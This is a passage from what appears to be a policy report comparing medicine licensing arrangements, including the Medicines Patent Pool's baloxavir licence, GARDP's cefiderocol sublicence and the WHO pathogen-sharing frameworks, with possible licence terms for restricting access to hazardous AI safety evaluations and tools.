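They must then meet and assess how much baloxavir is needed, including in countries outside the territory, and how much Roche and the sublicensees can make. They must work together to remove barriers such as limited supply, the country list and royalties, and Roche must negotiate in good faith. The pool may appoint extra manufacturers under different selection criteria, but it must agree on those criteria with Roche.

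Menghaney and Baker identify the lack of an automatic trigger as the main weakness. Under an automatic clause, a WHO declaration would immediately add countries to the territory and cancel the royalties. Manufacturers could plan for this and export as soon as the importing country's regulator allowed it. Under Roche's clause, the declaration only starts talks. Roche must negotiate honestly but does not have to agree. Until it does, the territory and the royalties stay the same.

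The pool would also find it hard to challenge a refusal in time. It would have to show that Roche had failed to negotiate in good faith, which is harder than showing that a declaration was made. Both the head licence and the sublicence send disputes to senior executives, then to mediation, then to arbitration. Under the sublicence, arbitration normally cannot begin for at least 105 days. If the head licence has a similar timetable, an influenza pandemic could spread around the world before the arbitrators met.

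Roche would probably have resisted an automatic clause, which would have let an outside body open the company's most profitable markets even for an outbreak that turned out to be mild. Under the negotiated version, the parties can also account for details nobody can know in advance, such as which factories have spare capacity.

Some of the preparation does not depend on these talks. Within three months of its first regulatory filing, each of the eleven manufacturers must discuss with the WHO how it could contribute to pandemic preparedness. At the United Nations event that Santos describes, the pool's director, Charles Gore, said that seasonal flu gives companies a reason to develop the drug before a pandemic. The manufacturers already have permission to supply 129 countries, so the emergency talks would matter most for China and the rich countries outside the territory, for extra manufacturers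 and for the 16 countries where royalties apply. An AI licence could contain a similar emergency clause that opened a restricted test or filter to more users after a declared incident.

### Income tiers and risk tiers

Roche's royalty tiers are based on ability to pay, using a World Bank classification of countries that neither Roche nor a manufacturer can change. If a country were in the wrong group, its royalty rate would be somewhat too high or too low. The tablets are the same everywhere, and a patient in Brazil can do no more harm with them than a patient in Malawi.

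Tiers for hazardous AI tools must be based on how trustworthy the user is and how much damage the tool could do, not on price. Someone who wants to use a biology evaluation to train a model for weapons work is no less dangerous after paying a 40% royalty. A trustworthy user needs good security as well as good intentions, since a thief could steal the files from a careless laboratory.

Wealth is a poor guide to whether an organisation can be trusted with a hazardous test. A public health institute in Malawi might have secure computers, named staff and a clear reason to run the test, but no money to pay for it. A well-funded start-up might refuse to say who would use it. Income tiers would give both the test and charge the start-up more. Under risk tiers, the institute could receive the test questions, while the start-up might get only a summary score from a test someone else ran. Both might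 be allowed to download a low-risk text filter.

A pool could decide access by risk and still set prices by income. The institute could then receive the hazardous test for free, and the start-up could pay the full price for its summary score. But the pool should never let a user pay for a higher level of access, and it would have to keep its own need for revenue from influencing decisions about access.

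Risk tiers would also cost more to run. The World Bank can classify a whole country from economic data, but an AI pool would have to assess each organisation, reassess it when its staff or owners changed, and hear appeals. It could not simply use nationality instead, because that would exclude some careful researchers and admit some careless ones.

In the baloxavir sublicence, manufacturers declare that they are not under sanctions, do not make or sell arms and do not support terrorism. This is a basic check on trustworthiness, but it relies largely on the company's own word, and every manufacturer that passes receives the same rights. An AI pool would have to verify such statements before handing over the files for a test that could help someone build a weapon.

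## What patent pools achieved and why other schemes failed

Economists who have studied the Medicines Patent Pool's older licences, most of them for HIV drugs, found that the pool greatly increases the number of licences but has a smaller and slower effect on which medicines reach the market. Nobody can yet measure what its baloxavir licence does for patients, because the pool named the manufacturers only in September 2026.

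### Many licences, fewer launches

Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, studied 173 products for HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C in 129 countries between 2005 and 2018. For each product, country and year with a patent in force, they recorded whether any generic company held a licence, from the pool or directly from the patent owner. Using the difference-in-differences method, they measured how licensing changed once a product entered the pool for a given country and subtracted the change over the same period for products and countries outside the pool.

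Entering the pool raised the chance of at least one licence by 66 percentage points, about five times the 13% average outside the pool. It also raised the number of licences for each product and country by 4.6.

The pool might have picked drugs that generic companies already wanted, so Galasso and Schankerman looked only at drugs that it had set out to license in 2010. The pool opened talks on all of them, but the talks succeeded for fewer than 40%. Licensing of the drugs for which they succeeded still rose by 60 percentage points relative to the others. The countries included in the licenses might also have differed from those left out, so the economists compared countries just above and just below the World Bank's threshold for upper-middle income, which patent owners often use to decide which countries to include. They again found a large increase in licensing.

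A licence only permits a company to sell a drug. For 32 of the countries, mostly middle-income ones outside sub-Saharan Africa, Galasso and Schankerman bought data on actual launches and sales. Their estimates for an average product and country are:

| | Outside the pool | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generic company has a licence | 11% | 84% |
| Chance of a launch if there is a licence | 62% | 12% |
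| Chance of both | 7% | 10% |

The pool added 73 percentage points to licensing but only three to launches. Galasso and Schankerman attribute much of the gap to bundling. A company that negotiates directly with a patent owner asks for the countries where it plans to sell, whereas a pool licence covers around a hundred countries at once, including many where the company has no such plans. If registering and distributing a drug in a small country would cost $500,000 and sales there would bring in $300,000, even a free licence would not make the launch worthwhile.

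Patent owners also scaled back their activity in a country once their drug was in the pool, and they did so faster than generic companies arrived. The HIV drug dolutegravir entered the pool in April 2014 and two large manufacturers signed up within three months, but no generics shipped before spring 2017. In the countries with sales data, the chance that any company had launched a pooled drug initially fell by about five percentage points, and the drop faded after about four years. By then the quantity sold was about 61% higher than it would otherwise have been. Total revenue hardly changed, which implies that prices fell.

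These estimates probably understate the long-run effect on launches. They leave out sub-Saharan Africa, which is central to the pool's HIV work, and more than half of the pooled products and countries had joined within the previous five years. In the journal version, Galasso and Schankerman (2024) again conclude that the pool increases entry and sales, but by much less than it increases licensing.

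### Generic supply and later research

Wang (2019), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, applied the same general method to records of public purchases of HIV drugs. Adding a drug to the pool for a country raised the generic share of purchases there by about seven percentage points, according to UMass Amherst, Wang's university. The effect was stronger where the drug was patented, and also outside sub-Saharan Africa, where generics had a smaller share to begin with. Galasso and Schankerman found a similar pattern in licensing. The pool made the most difference in small countries outside the region and less in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Mozambique, which already had direct licences because of their large numbers of patients.

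A higher generic share shows that manufacturers used their licences. It does not necessarily mean that more people received treatment, because generics may have replaced the original brand.

Wang also examined whether cheap licensing discourages research, and found that follow-on trials and drug approvals rose slightly. Wang's article in The Conversation, *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, explains that companies outside the pool ran more trials of drug combinations containing pooled compounds, while owners inside it shifted towards developing new compounds. The increase is weak evidence that pools encourage research, but it counts against the fear that they damage it.

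### Savings compared with a world without the pool

*Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs* (Juneja, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the pool's HIV licences would save $2.3 billion by 2028. The pool's costs over the period came to $53.8 million, so each dollar spent would save about $43. Juneja and Gupta worked for the pool, and their two co-authors were at Harvard.

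Most of the estimate is a projection, and it depends on what would have happened without the pool. The researchers credited the pool with a country only if a patent blocked generics there, the patent owner's earlier licences had left the country out, and the pool's licence let generics in. For example, the drug company ViiV had already licensed its HIV drugs for 67 countries. The pool's licence allowed generics in 131, so the researchers credited the pool with the additional 64. For those countries, they multiplied the expected number of patients by the gap between the owner's discounted price and the likely generic price.

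This is stricter than crediting the pool with every sale, but it assumes that owners would never have widened their own licences. It also assumes that the same number of people would have been treated at the higher price, so it leaves out any lives saved. If the price gap were 20% smaller than projected, the savings would fall by $462 million.

According to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the pool's licensees have supplied 62.14 billion doses since 2010, enough for 168 million patient-years of treatment. (One patient-year is usually a year's treatment for one person.) The pool estimates that only 6.7 million of those patient-years, or 4%, would not have happened without its licences. It puts the money saved so far at $2.6 billion and the deaths averted at 62,000.

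The Medicines Patent Pool's *Impact* page explains that some buyers would otherwise have bought the same product at a higher price. Those purchases count towards the savings but not the extra patients. The pool calculates all these figures itself, using a method it developed with outside consultants.

### Why owners join

A patent owner gives up little by licensing its patent in a market where it sells almost nothing. Galasso and Schankerman point out that in a small, poor country the cost of negotiating and policing a licence can exceed the royalties. The pool takes over most of that work. The owner also gains a reputation for generosity, helped by the pool's publicity. Mermelstein and Stevens (2021), in *TRIPS to Where?*, report the more critical view that companies use such licences to look virtuous and to weaken the case for compulsory licences.

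Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) published an economic model of the owner's decision in *Nature Biotechnology*. Their pool sets royalties as low as it can while ensuring that each owner earns at least as much as it would by licensing its technology alone (the participation condition). If an owner would earn nothing alone, even a royalty-free licence meets this condition. If an owner expects large profits in a country, the pool has to match them or leave that country out.

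When a product needs patents from several owners, a pool can lower the price without costing the owners anything. Suppose two companies each own a patent that vaccine manufacturers need. With no royalties, manufacturers would sell 12 million doses, and each dollar of royalty per dose would reduce sales by one million.

If the companies license separately, each does best by charging $4 a dose. The total royalty is $8, manufacturers sell 4 million doses and each company earns $16 million. Both charge too much because neither considers how its royalty reduces the other's income. A pool could charge $4 for the two patents together. Sales would double to 8 million doses, and each company would still earn $16 million.

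With three owners, the total royalty would fall from $9 to $3 and sales would triple. Versaevel and colleagues similarly find that the gains to buyers grow more than proportionally with the number of patents and owners. They expect this to matter for mRNA vaccines and biological cancer drugs, which often involve many patents. This benefit does not apply to a drug such as baloxavir, where the pool deals with a single owner. An AI evaluation that combined one company's questions with another's software could have the same stacked fees.

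Governments can also make staying out less attractive. On 18 March 2020, Israel allowed imports of generic versions of Kaletra, AbbVie's HIV drug, as a possible Covid-19 treatment. Two days later, AbbVie announced that it would stop enforcing its Kaletra patents worldwide. *Voluntary Intellectual Property Pledges and COVID-19* (Contreras, 2024) reports that many observers saw this as a response to Israel, and perhaps as an attempt to deter other governments from doing the same.

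A compulsory licence can cost a patent owner a lot of money. Mermelstein and Stevens cite a review of 24 cases in which prices fell by 66% to 74%. But they count only three successful attempts to issue one between 2016 and the start of the pandemic, partly because rich countries put political pressure on governments that try.

### The Covid-19 pool and the Open COVID Pledge

In May 2020 the WHO launched the Covid-19 Technology Access Pool, with the support of thirty countries. It invited owners to share patents and manufacturing knowledge for tests, treatments and vaccines, so that more companies around the world could make them. According to Contreras, owners contributed little or no technology, and drug companies stayed away. He suggests they expected large profits from selling to governments, and adds that they had legitimate concerns about the quality of products made under open licences.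 The pool failed the participation condition because drug companies could earn far more alone, and the WHO had no money to make up the difference.

Some smaller owners and public institutions did share technology later. In August 2023, three months after the WHO ended the global emergency, the Medicines Patent Pool, a partner in the WHO scheme, signed licences for a vaccine from the company Medigen, a Spanish vaccine candidate and a Chilean antibody test. A licence from the Korean company SD Biosensor for its rapid test technology may prove more useful. The Nigerian company Codix Bio took a sublicence in 2025, and the technology is now used for malaria and HIV tests.

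Large drug companies were more willing to license Covid-19 pills through the Medicines Patent Pool, which let them keep their main markets. Merck, Pfizer and Shionogi signed licences that together covered 119 countries. A generic version of Pfizer's pill passed the WHO's quality checks about a year after regulators first authorised the original, whereas generics of earlier HIV drugs had taken more than three years. But by then vaccines were already available, many countries did little testing, and demand stayed low. At least 16 countries are known to have received the generic pills.

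The Open COVID Pledge, which Contreras helped to organise, required much less of owners. A company promised not to enforce its patents and copyrights against anyone working to diagnose, prevent, contain or treat Covid-19. The promise was legally binding but temporary, and users did not have to sign anything or pay. Intel joined first, followed by Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and others. By mid-June 2020 more than thirty organisations had pledged about 500,000 patents.

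Most of these patents belonged to technology companies and covered areas such as contact tracing and data handling. Drug and vaccine makers contributed little. Covid-19 was a sideline for most technology companies, so they gave up almost nothing by making the pledge.

Nobody knows how much people used the pledged patents. Contreras is optimistic that the pledge encouraged some companies to develop products, but acknowledges that its effect is hard to measure. Users did not have to register, which made the pledge easy to use but left no record of who relied on it. The pledge also did not require patent owners to teach anyone how to make a product.

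In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents against vaccine makers during the pandemic. In August 2022 it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, arguing that the promise no longer bound it. Users can't safely invest based on a temporary promise unless it has a clear end date.

### Lenacapavir and the countries left out

Gilead licensed lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, directly to generic manufacturers rather than through the pool. Its licences cover 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to Scripps News' *Approval of a generic HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026). The US regulator approved the first generic only 16 months after the original, according to Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026). The manufacturer, Dr. Reddy's, has promised a price of $40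 per person per year.

The first deliveries of generic lenacapavir reached Zambia and Uganda in November 2026 (The Global Fund, *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*, 2026). It is too early to know how many infections they will prevent, but a patent owner can evidently get a generic to market quickly without a patent pool.

Permission to make the injection may not be enough. People starting on it also need lenacapavir tablets for the first two days, and the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable warns in *Lenacapavir* (2026) that a lack of tablets could undermine the programme.

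*Alimatravir Should Cost $3 a Year*, by the same campaigners at Make Medicines Affordable, also criticises Gilead for excluding countries with high rates of new HIV infections, which must then pay whatever the company charges. It makes the same complaint about Merck's direct licences for a monthly pill, which cover 129 countries, and about ViiV's licence for another preventive injection. ViiV's licence went through the Medicines Patent Pool, so using a pool does not solve the problem.

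Mermelstein and Stevens explain that whether the pool's licences cover a country depends mainly on its income group, earlier licences and the patent owner's consent, regardless of medical need. The licences have often excluded Thailand and Malaysia despite their high rates of HIV or hepatitis C. The income line can also be arbitrary. Galasso and Schankerman found that, among countries within $500 per person of the upper-middle-income threshold, the pool's licences covered 56% of possible product and country combinations below the line and 18% above it.

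The participation condition explains these exclusions but does not justify them. Owners leave out middle-income countries because they can make money there, and a pool that had to include them might get no licence. Those countries can still issue compulsory licences. Thailand did so for seven drugs and saved about $370 million over five years, according to research that Mermelstein and Stevens cite. A voluntary scheme works best where owners have little to lose, so users whom owners see as good customers or rivals need some other arrangement.

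### What a later scheme should count

An organisation that licensed AI safety tools could sign up a hundred laboratories in its first year and achieve very little, because a laboratory has no reason to refuse a free bundle of ten tests even if it has the staff to run only one. The organisation should count how many laboratories have each tool working, how many evaluations they complete, and how often a developer fixes or delays a model because of the results. If laboratories download the tools, the licence would have to require them to report these figures.

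These figures would also need a comparison. Galasso and Schankerman could measure the pool's effect because they had records of direct licences from before it existed and of negotiations that had failed. Before it opens, an AI scheme could record which laboratories already have access to which tools, and it could later follow up the applicants it turned away. It should also check whether owners stop supporting their existing users once a tool is in the scheme. If owners withdraw this support as quickly as some drug companies did, fewer laboratories might be able to run a test in the scheme's first years than before it opened.

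## Licence terms against diversion and misuse

A drug company can charge little for a medicine in Kenya and a lot in Germany only if the Kenyan supply stays out of Germany. Many restrictions in health licences exist to protect this price difference. If a trader ships the cheap medicine to a rich country, the patent owner loses money, but patients there still get a drug that works.

Health contracts also address two dangers to the public. When doctors overuse an antibiotic, resistant bacteria spread and the drug stops working for other patients. A laboratory that mishandles a dangerous virus could start an outbreak. Misuse of AI safety tools resembles these dangers more than it resembles resale. A dangerous-capability evaluation becomes less reliable as developers tune their models to it. Someone could also use it to build a more dangerous model, as they could use a stolen virus to start an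 epidemic. An AI licence that copied only the clauses against resale would protect the owner's income but do little for anyone else.

### The cefiderocol licence

Cefiderocol, an antibiotic from the Japanese company Shionogi, works against several kinds of bacteria that resist other drugs. Doctors are supposed to reserve it for infections with few other treatments. In June 2022 Shionogi licensed it for 135 countries to the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a non-profit based in Geneva. According to *First-of-its-kind License Agreement Forges Path to Expand Antibiotic Access* (Cohn, Morgan and Ripin, 2022), this was the first such licence for an antibiotic, apart from tuberculosis drugs. Cohn, Morgan and Ripin worked for GARDP, Shionogi and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which led the choice of manufacturer.

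GARDP's *Manufacturing Sublicense and Technology Transfer Agreement* (2023) allows Orchid Pharma, an Indian antibiotics company, to make cefiderocol but not to market it. A company that wants to sell the drug in a particular country needs a separate commercial sublicence, and both GARDP and Shionogi must approve the company. Orchid can also apply for a commercial sublicence.

### Controls on where the drug goes

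Orchid may produce cefiderocol at only one address, an industrial estate at Alathur near Chennai. It can test samples or store goods elsewhere in India, but it needs GARDP's written consent before a contractor does any of the production. GARDP and Shionogi can inspect the plant on ten working days' notice.

Orchid may not supply the active ingredient to anyone. It can sell only the finished drug, and only to GARDP or to companies with a commercial sublicence. The contract gives no reason for this restriction, but a likely one is that another company could turn bulk powder into vials under its own label, and nobody could trace them to Orchid.

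Orchid must identify each batch under an international tracing standard, so that investigators can trace a vial found in the wrong country to its source. It also reports to GARDP every quarter how many units it has made, how many it has sold to each customer and how many remain in stock. GARDP can check whether these figures add up. If Orchid made 100,000 vials, sold 70,000 and had 25,000 left, it would have to account for the other 5,000.

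The sublicence contains a flow-down term so that the restrictions still apply after Orchid has sold the drug. Orchid must include a clause in every supply agreement to ensure that the customer, and "any subsequent purchasers", do not sell, export or donate the drug outside the countries where the customer may sell it. GARDP reads each supply agreement before Orchid signs. The term still relies on every buyer to pass the clause on, because if a wholesaler forgets to include it, the next buyer has not agreed to the restrictions.

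GARDP can end the sublicence if Orchid sells cefiderocol, directly or through someone else, for use outside the 135 countries. Orchid keeps its rights if a commercial sublicensee diverted the drug without Orchid's knowledge and Orchid tries hard to stop it. Either side can ask a court for an urgent order, because both accept that money might not repair the damage. Shionogi has valuable sales to protect. The US government bought $37 million worth of cefiderocol for its emergency preparedness programme, according to CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*.

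The contract also restricts dealings with people and countries under sanctions. Orchid declares that, as far as it knows, neither it nor its directors and staff are under sanctions, and it promises not to deal with anyone who is, unless the relevant government permits it. The 135 countries include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, so Orchid can supply patients there if it first obtains any permission that sanctions require. Roche's baloxavir licence, by contrast, excludes North Korea. GARDP or Shionogi can tell Orchid to stop shipments immediately if they think a delivery might break sanctions law.

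### Stewardship aims and duties

A stewardship term imposes a duty to promote appropriate use. For antibiotics, appropriate use means giving the right drug to the right patient for no longer than necessary. Cohn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the sublicences and their access plans would contain clauses requiring appropriate use.

The contract with Orchid is weaker than that description suggests. Its opening lists good stewardship and affordable supply among the shared aims, but all six deadlines in the attached access plan concern production and regulatory filings. Orchid may have further duties under Shionogi's original licence, because it must obey any terms that apply to sublicensees. The commercial sublicences are a more natural place for rules on promotion and prescribing, because the companies that sign them will deal with hospitals.

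The field of use helps with stewardship by limiting the licence to certain bacterial infections in patients "with limited treatment options". But a manufacturer can't see who receives a vial. Doctors decide whether a patient has other options, and hospitals decide whether to question that judgement. Fierce Pharma's *Shionogi quests to slay antibiotic resistance with cefiderocol licensing and collaboration troika* reported that the partners planned to work with health ministries on stewardship programmes in hospitals. Those programmes would operate outside Orchid's contract.

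The most precise duty concerns wastewater. Bacteria can develop resistance when a factory releases traces of an antibiotic into a river. Orchid must keep the concentration of cefiderocol in its wastewater within limits proposed by an industry alliance. If the alliance has no data for the drug, the ceiling is 0.05 micrograms per litre or the lowest amount a laboratory can detect. An inspector can verify compliance by testing a sample, whereas verifying "appropriate use" takes medical judgement in thousands of separate cases. Orchid must also report any environmental accident within 48 hours.

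Orchid also has conflicting motives. It runs a division that teaches hospitals about responsible antibiotic use. In a transcript published by AlphaStreet, the company describes the division as "a key success factor in driving the adoption" of cefiderocol in India. The same staff might both teach doctors when to withhold the drug and help sell it. An AI company that both sold a model and approved requests to test it would have a similar conflict.

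### What the manufacturer gets in return

Orchid has to build a dedicated plant for a drug that doctors should use sparingly, and the contract limits its profit. Orchid may charge the cost of production plus an initial margin of at most 25%, so if a vial cost $40 to make, it could charge $50. GARDP can audit the costs. If Orchid finds a cheaper method, it must share the benefit with its customers.

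In return, GARDP promises not to license another manufacturer for five years, until September 2028. The promise lasts two more years if demand in the 135 countries is no more than 1.5 million doses a year and Orchid can supply it. Orchid loses this protection if it stops working diligently towards the deadlines in its access plan or otherwise breaks the contract. Lawyers would still call the licence non-exclusive, but in practice Orchid has the market to itself while it meets its obligations.

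GARDP also protected itself against dependence on a single supplier. Shionogi agreed to teach its manufacturing process only once, so a second manufacturer would have to learn from Orchid. GARDP can require Orchid to train that manufacturer at any time, and Orchid must pay for the training if GARDP asks for it because Orchid broke the contract. GARDP can also end the contract with 15 months' notice, without giving a reason. If it does so during the first five years of sales, it must repay Orchid's unrecovered investment in the plant.

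### Progress since 2022

Orchid made the active ingredient at laboratory scale in 2024, according to GARDP's *Cefiderocol*. It has since produced its first engineering batches, which are trial runs of the manufacturing process, according to GARDP's *Annual Report 2025*. FilingReader reported in November 2025 that the plant building was nearly complete and that Orchid hoped to be ready for production by March 2026. That date has since slipped by about a year. Quartr's *Orchid Pharma (ORCHPHARMA) investor relations material* lists targets of December 2026 for commissioning the plant and January to March 2027 for validation and initial batches. Orchid would then need approval to launch the drug in India.

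Orchid may still meet its contract deadlines, which run from its first technical meeting with Shionogi and GARDP. It has 44 months from that meeting to apply to the WHO's prequalification programme. If the meeting took place when the parties signed the contract, that deadline would be May 2027.

As of December 2026, Orchid does not appear to have sold any cefiderocol under the licence, so nobody has tested whether the batch tracing would catch a diverted vial, whether customers would pass the restrictions on or whether doctors would use the drug sparingly. GARDP, Shionogi and Kenya's health ministry have been working to introduce cefiderocol in Kenya. Their experience could show how well hospitals there control a last-resort antibiotic, but little about Orchid's contract. People drafting an AI licence could borrow the wording of the cefiderocol terms, but those terms have not yet been shown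 to work.

### Sharing influenza viruses

Vaccine makers need samples of new influenza viruses, and the countries where those viruses appear often can't afford the vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. WHO member states responded by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal flu.

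Under the framework, national laboratories send samples to an international network of laboratories that the WHO coordinates. The network identifies new strains and prepares viruses from which companies can make vaccines. Two standard contracts, called material transfer agreements, govern where the samples go.

The first contract covers transfers between laboratories in the network. The laboratories agree to handle the material safely, credit the scientists who supplied it and involve them in the research where possible. The contract also states that neither the supplier nor the recipient should seek intellectual property rights over the samples.

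Vaccine companies, makers of diagnostic tests and universities outside the network sign the other contract, directly with the WHO. They must follow safety guidelines and may pass a sample only to someone who also has a contract with the WHO. This solves a weakness in Orchid's flow-down term, because a new recipient makes its promises to the WHO and the WHO doesn't have to rely on a chain of private sales contracts.

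What recipients give back depends on what they do. A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its vaccine output to the WHO during a pandemic
- reserve at least 10% of that output for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
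- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license it to them, or to the WHO, without royalties

The WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%. A company that chose the first two commitments at 10% and made 50 million doses a month would donate 5 million and sell another 5 million at an affordable price. Companies that make other products, such as diagnostic tests, choose one commitment from a different list. The WHO asks universities only to consider contributing. Manufacturers that use the network also pay a combined total of about $28 million a year, which the framework set at half of the network's running costs.

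An AI pool could use the same exchange. Laboratories that received an evaluation could return corrections, results from new models or a share of their computing time. AI companies could help fund the organisation that maintained the pool. A university with little money could contribute in kind, as manufacturers can under the framework.

The framework has two limitations that would matter for AI. Its obligations cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, so a company that finds a virus's sequence in a database can have the DNA made and start work on a vaccine without signing anything. Someone who reads a detailed description of a dangerous-capability evaluation could likewise write a similar one. Also, no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so the WHO has never had to collect the promised vaccines from a company whose own government wanted them first.

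The contracts also do relatively little to keep the viruses secure. They refer recipients to the WHO's safety guidelines and to national standards, and governments do most of the enforcement. In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register with the government before it can hold highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, and staff with access undergo a security check. A laboratory that broke these rules could face prosecution regardless of its contract with the WHO.

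### The unfinished pathogen-sharing annex

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is meant to extend this kind of exchange to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20% of their output of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, and donate at least half of that. Member states left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they must adopt before any country can sign the agreement.

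WHO member states have not yet finalized the PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement. On 22 May 2026, the World Health Assembly extended the negotiations by a year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In November, the member states repeated that they intended to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). A special session could have adopted the annex as early as the end of 2026, but Buder found that negotiators considered this unlikely.

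The July 2026 talks produced two competing models, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both would use laboratories coordinated by the WHO, recognised databases for genetic sequences and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, who may receive them and when a recipient starts to owe something in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round also ended without consensus. Countries were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, including whether to leave out influenza viruses.

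Negotiators also disagree about how much of each contract to fix in advance. More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Some governments want complete contracts in the annex, while others prefer a list of minimum requirements, with the WHO negotiating the rest with each manufacturer. An AI pool would face the same choice. A standard contract would prevent a powerful company from negotiating away the security terms, but a negotiated one might persuade more companies to take part.

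James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, doubts that controlling access to samples gives the WHO much power over manufacturers. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Proving that it used a particular sample or sequence may be technically impractical, and the restrictions can slow scientists who need to work together in an emergency. Love would attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the finished product, because a manufacturer can't avoid those steps.

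Love's objection is strongest for genetic sequences, which are easy to copy and combine. It also applies to AI tools that a large company could build for itself, since the company could decline the licence. It is weaker when a tool is scarce and its owner hosts it, because users then depend on the owner for continued access.

### Translating the terms for AI

Most of these health terms have a possible AI counterpart, but some lose much of their force in translation.

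| Health term | Possible AI term | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One named factory | One named computing environment, with a list of machines and of staff who have access | A copied file runs just as well elsewhere |
| No transfer of the active ingredient | Customers receive scores or a hosted service, but no questions or weights | Some researchers need the files themselves |
| Batch tracing | A differently marked copy for each licensee, and a log of every use | Users can alter marks and switch off logs |
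| Flow-down terms | The same conditions for contractors and partner laboratories | A stranger who finds a leaked copy has agreed to nothing |
| Sanctions checks | Checks of identity, ownership and purpose | No official list names every careless or malicious user |
| Wastewater limits | Rules for storing and deleting records of hazardous answers | Nobody has set a safe limit |
| Stewardship plan | A use plan | No doctor or pharmacist stands between the tool and its user |
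| Conditional exclusivity | A limited period as the only licensed host | A slow host delays everyone |

The named computing environment would work best if the owner or a trusted host ran it, because licensees could then use the tool without receiving the files. If a licensee ran it, the clause would be weaker than the original, because a laboratory could copy the files and quickly set up a second environment unnoticed. Nobody could do the same with the plant that Orchid has spent years building.

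Marking each licensee's copy could help the owner trace a leak. Suppose ten of an evaluation's 200 tasks each have two equally difficult wordings. The owner could make 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different copies by choosing one wording for each of the ten. If the questions appeared online, the owner could use the wordings to identify the licensee whose copy had leaked. But two licensees who compared their copies could find the differences and remove them. The mark would also not show whether the licensee leaked the file or a thief stole it.

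The stock check on cefiderocol can reveal theft, as stolen vials would be missing from Orchid's stock. Downloaded files have no equivalent check because a laboratory still has its evaluation after someone steals a copy, and its records may look normal. Logs are more useful for a hosted tool, since the host keeps them and the user can't edit them.

A use plan would state which models a laboratory intended to test, who would run the tests, how many runs they needed and who would see the results. The laboratory could also save the private questions for a final test before a model's release, as doctors save a last-resort drug, and use public questions for routine checks during training. If it planned to test four models ten times each, the owner would expect 40 runs in the log and could ask about any extra ones. These limits would keep the questions useful for longer and might expose someone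 who was using the test to train a model.

The use plan is the weakest of these adaptations from global health. A doctor who prescribes cefiderocol has examined the patient, is usually not the person who wants the drug, and can lose the right to practise. In an AI laboratory, the people who want to run a test would usually also decide whether they needed to. An independent reviewer could partly fill this gap. Many universities have biosafety committees that review experiments with dangerous microbes, and these could perhaps approve use plans for biology evaluations, though they would need training in AI. Most start-ups have no such committee.

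Regulators also reinforce the health terms, whereas AI safety tools have no equivalent regulator. GARDP notes that WHO prequalification can shorten national approval to 90 days in participating countries. Orchid therefore has a commercial reason to meet the standard, beyond its promise to GARDP. A regulator can also act against sellers of unapproved cefiderocol who never signed a licence and so aren't bound by its terms.

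Governments could supply some of this leverage at the point of sale, as Love proposes for pandemic products. They could refuse to buy a model, or to approve it where the law requires approval, unless its developer had passed a licensed evaluation and followed the rules for using it. A developer that wanted those sales could not avoid this by building its own test. The requirement would not affect someone who used a leaked evaluation in private and had nothing to sell.

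## Which legal rights an AI licence can rest on

A factory in India that made baloxavir without a licence from the Medicines Patent Pool would infringe Roche's patent, even if it had signed nothing and worked out the chemistry itself. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the pool's conditions by refusing to sign. The owner of an AI safety tool rarely has a right that strong. The table shows whom an owner can generally sue under US law, which is the source of most of the cases below.

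| Right | A licensee who breaks the terms | Someone who gets the file from that licensee | Someone who builds the same thing independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright | Yes, if the breach involves unauthorised copying or adaptation | Yes, if they copy or adapt it | No |
| Trade secret | Yes | Only if they knew, or should have known, that the licensee had no right to share it | No |
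| Contract | Yes | Usually not | No |

Patents cover little of what makes a safety tool valuable. A laboratory can't patent a set of test questions or a model's weights, though it might patent a new way to score answers or train a sparse autoencoder. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a US appeals court rejected patents that applied ordinary machine learning to the new task of scheduling broadcasts and live events. Patent offices also normally publish an application after 18 months, which would expose a hazardous method. A test may be out of date by the time they grant its patent.

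### Copyright in weights and test questions

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argue that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable. US copyright protects what a human author expresses. Engineers choose a model's design and training data, but an algorithm sets the weights. Similarly, the user writes a prompt, but the model generates the output. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, a copyright licence permits only what was already allowed, and a user who ignores its conditions does not infringe copyright.

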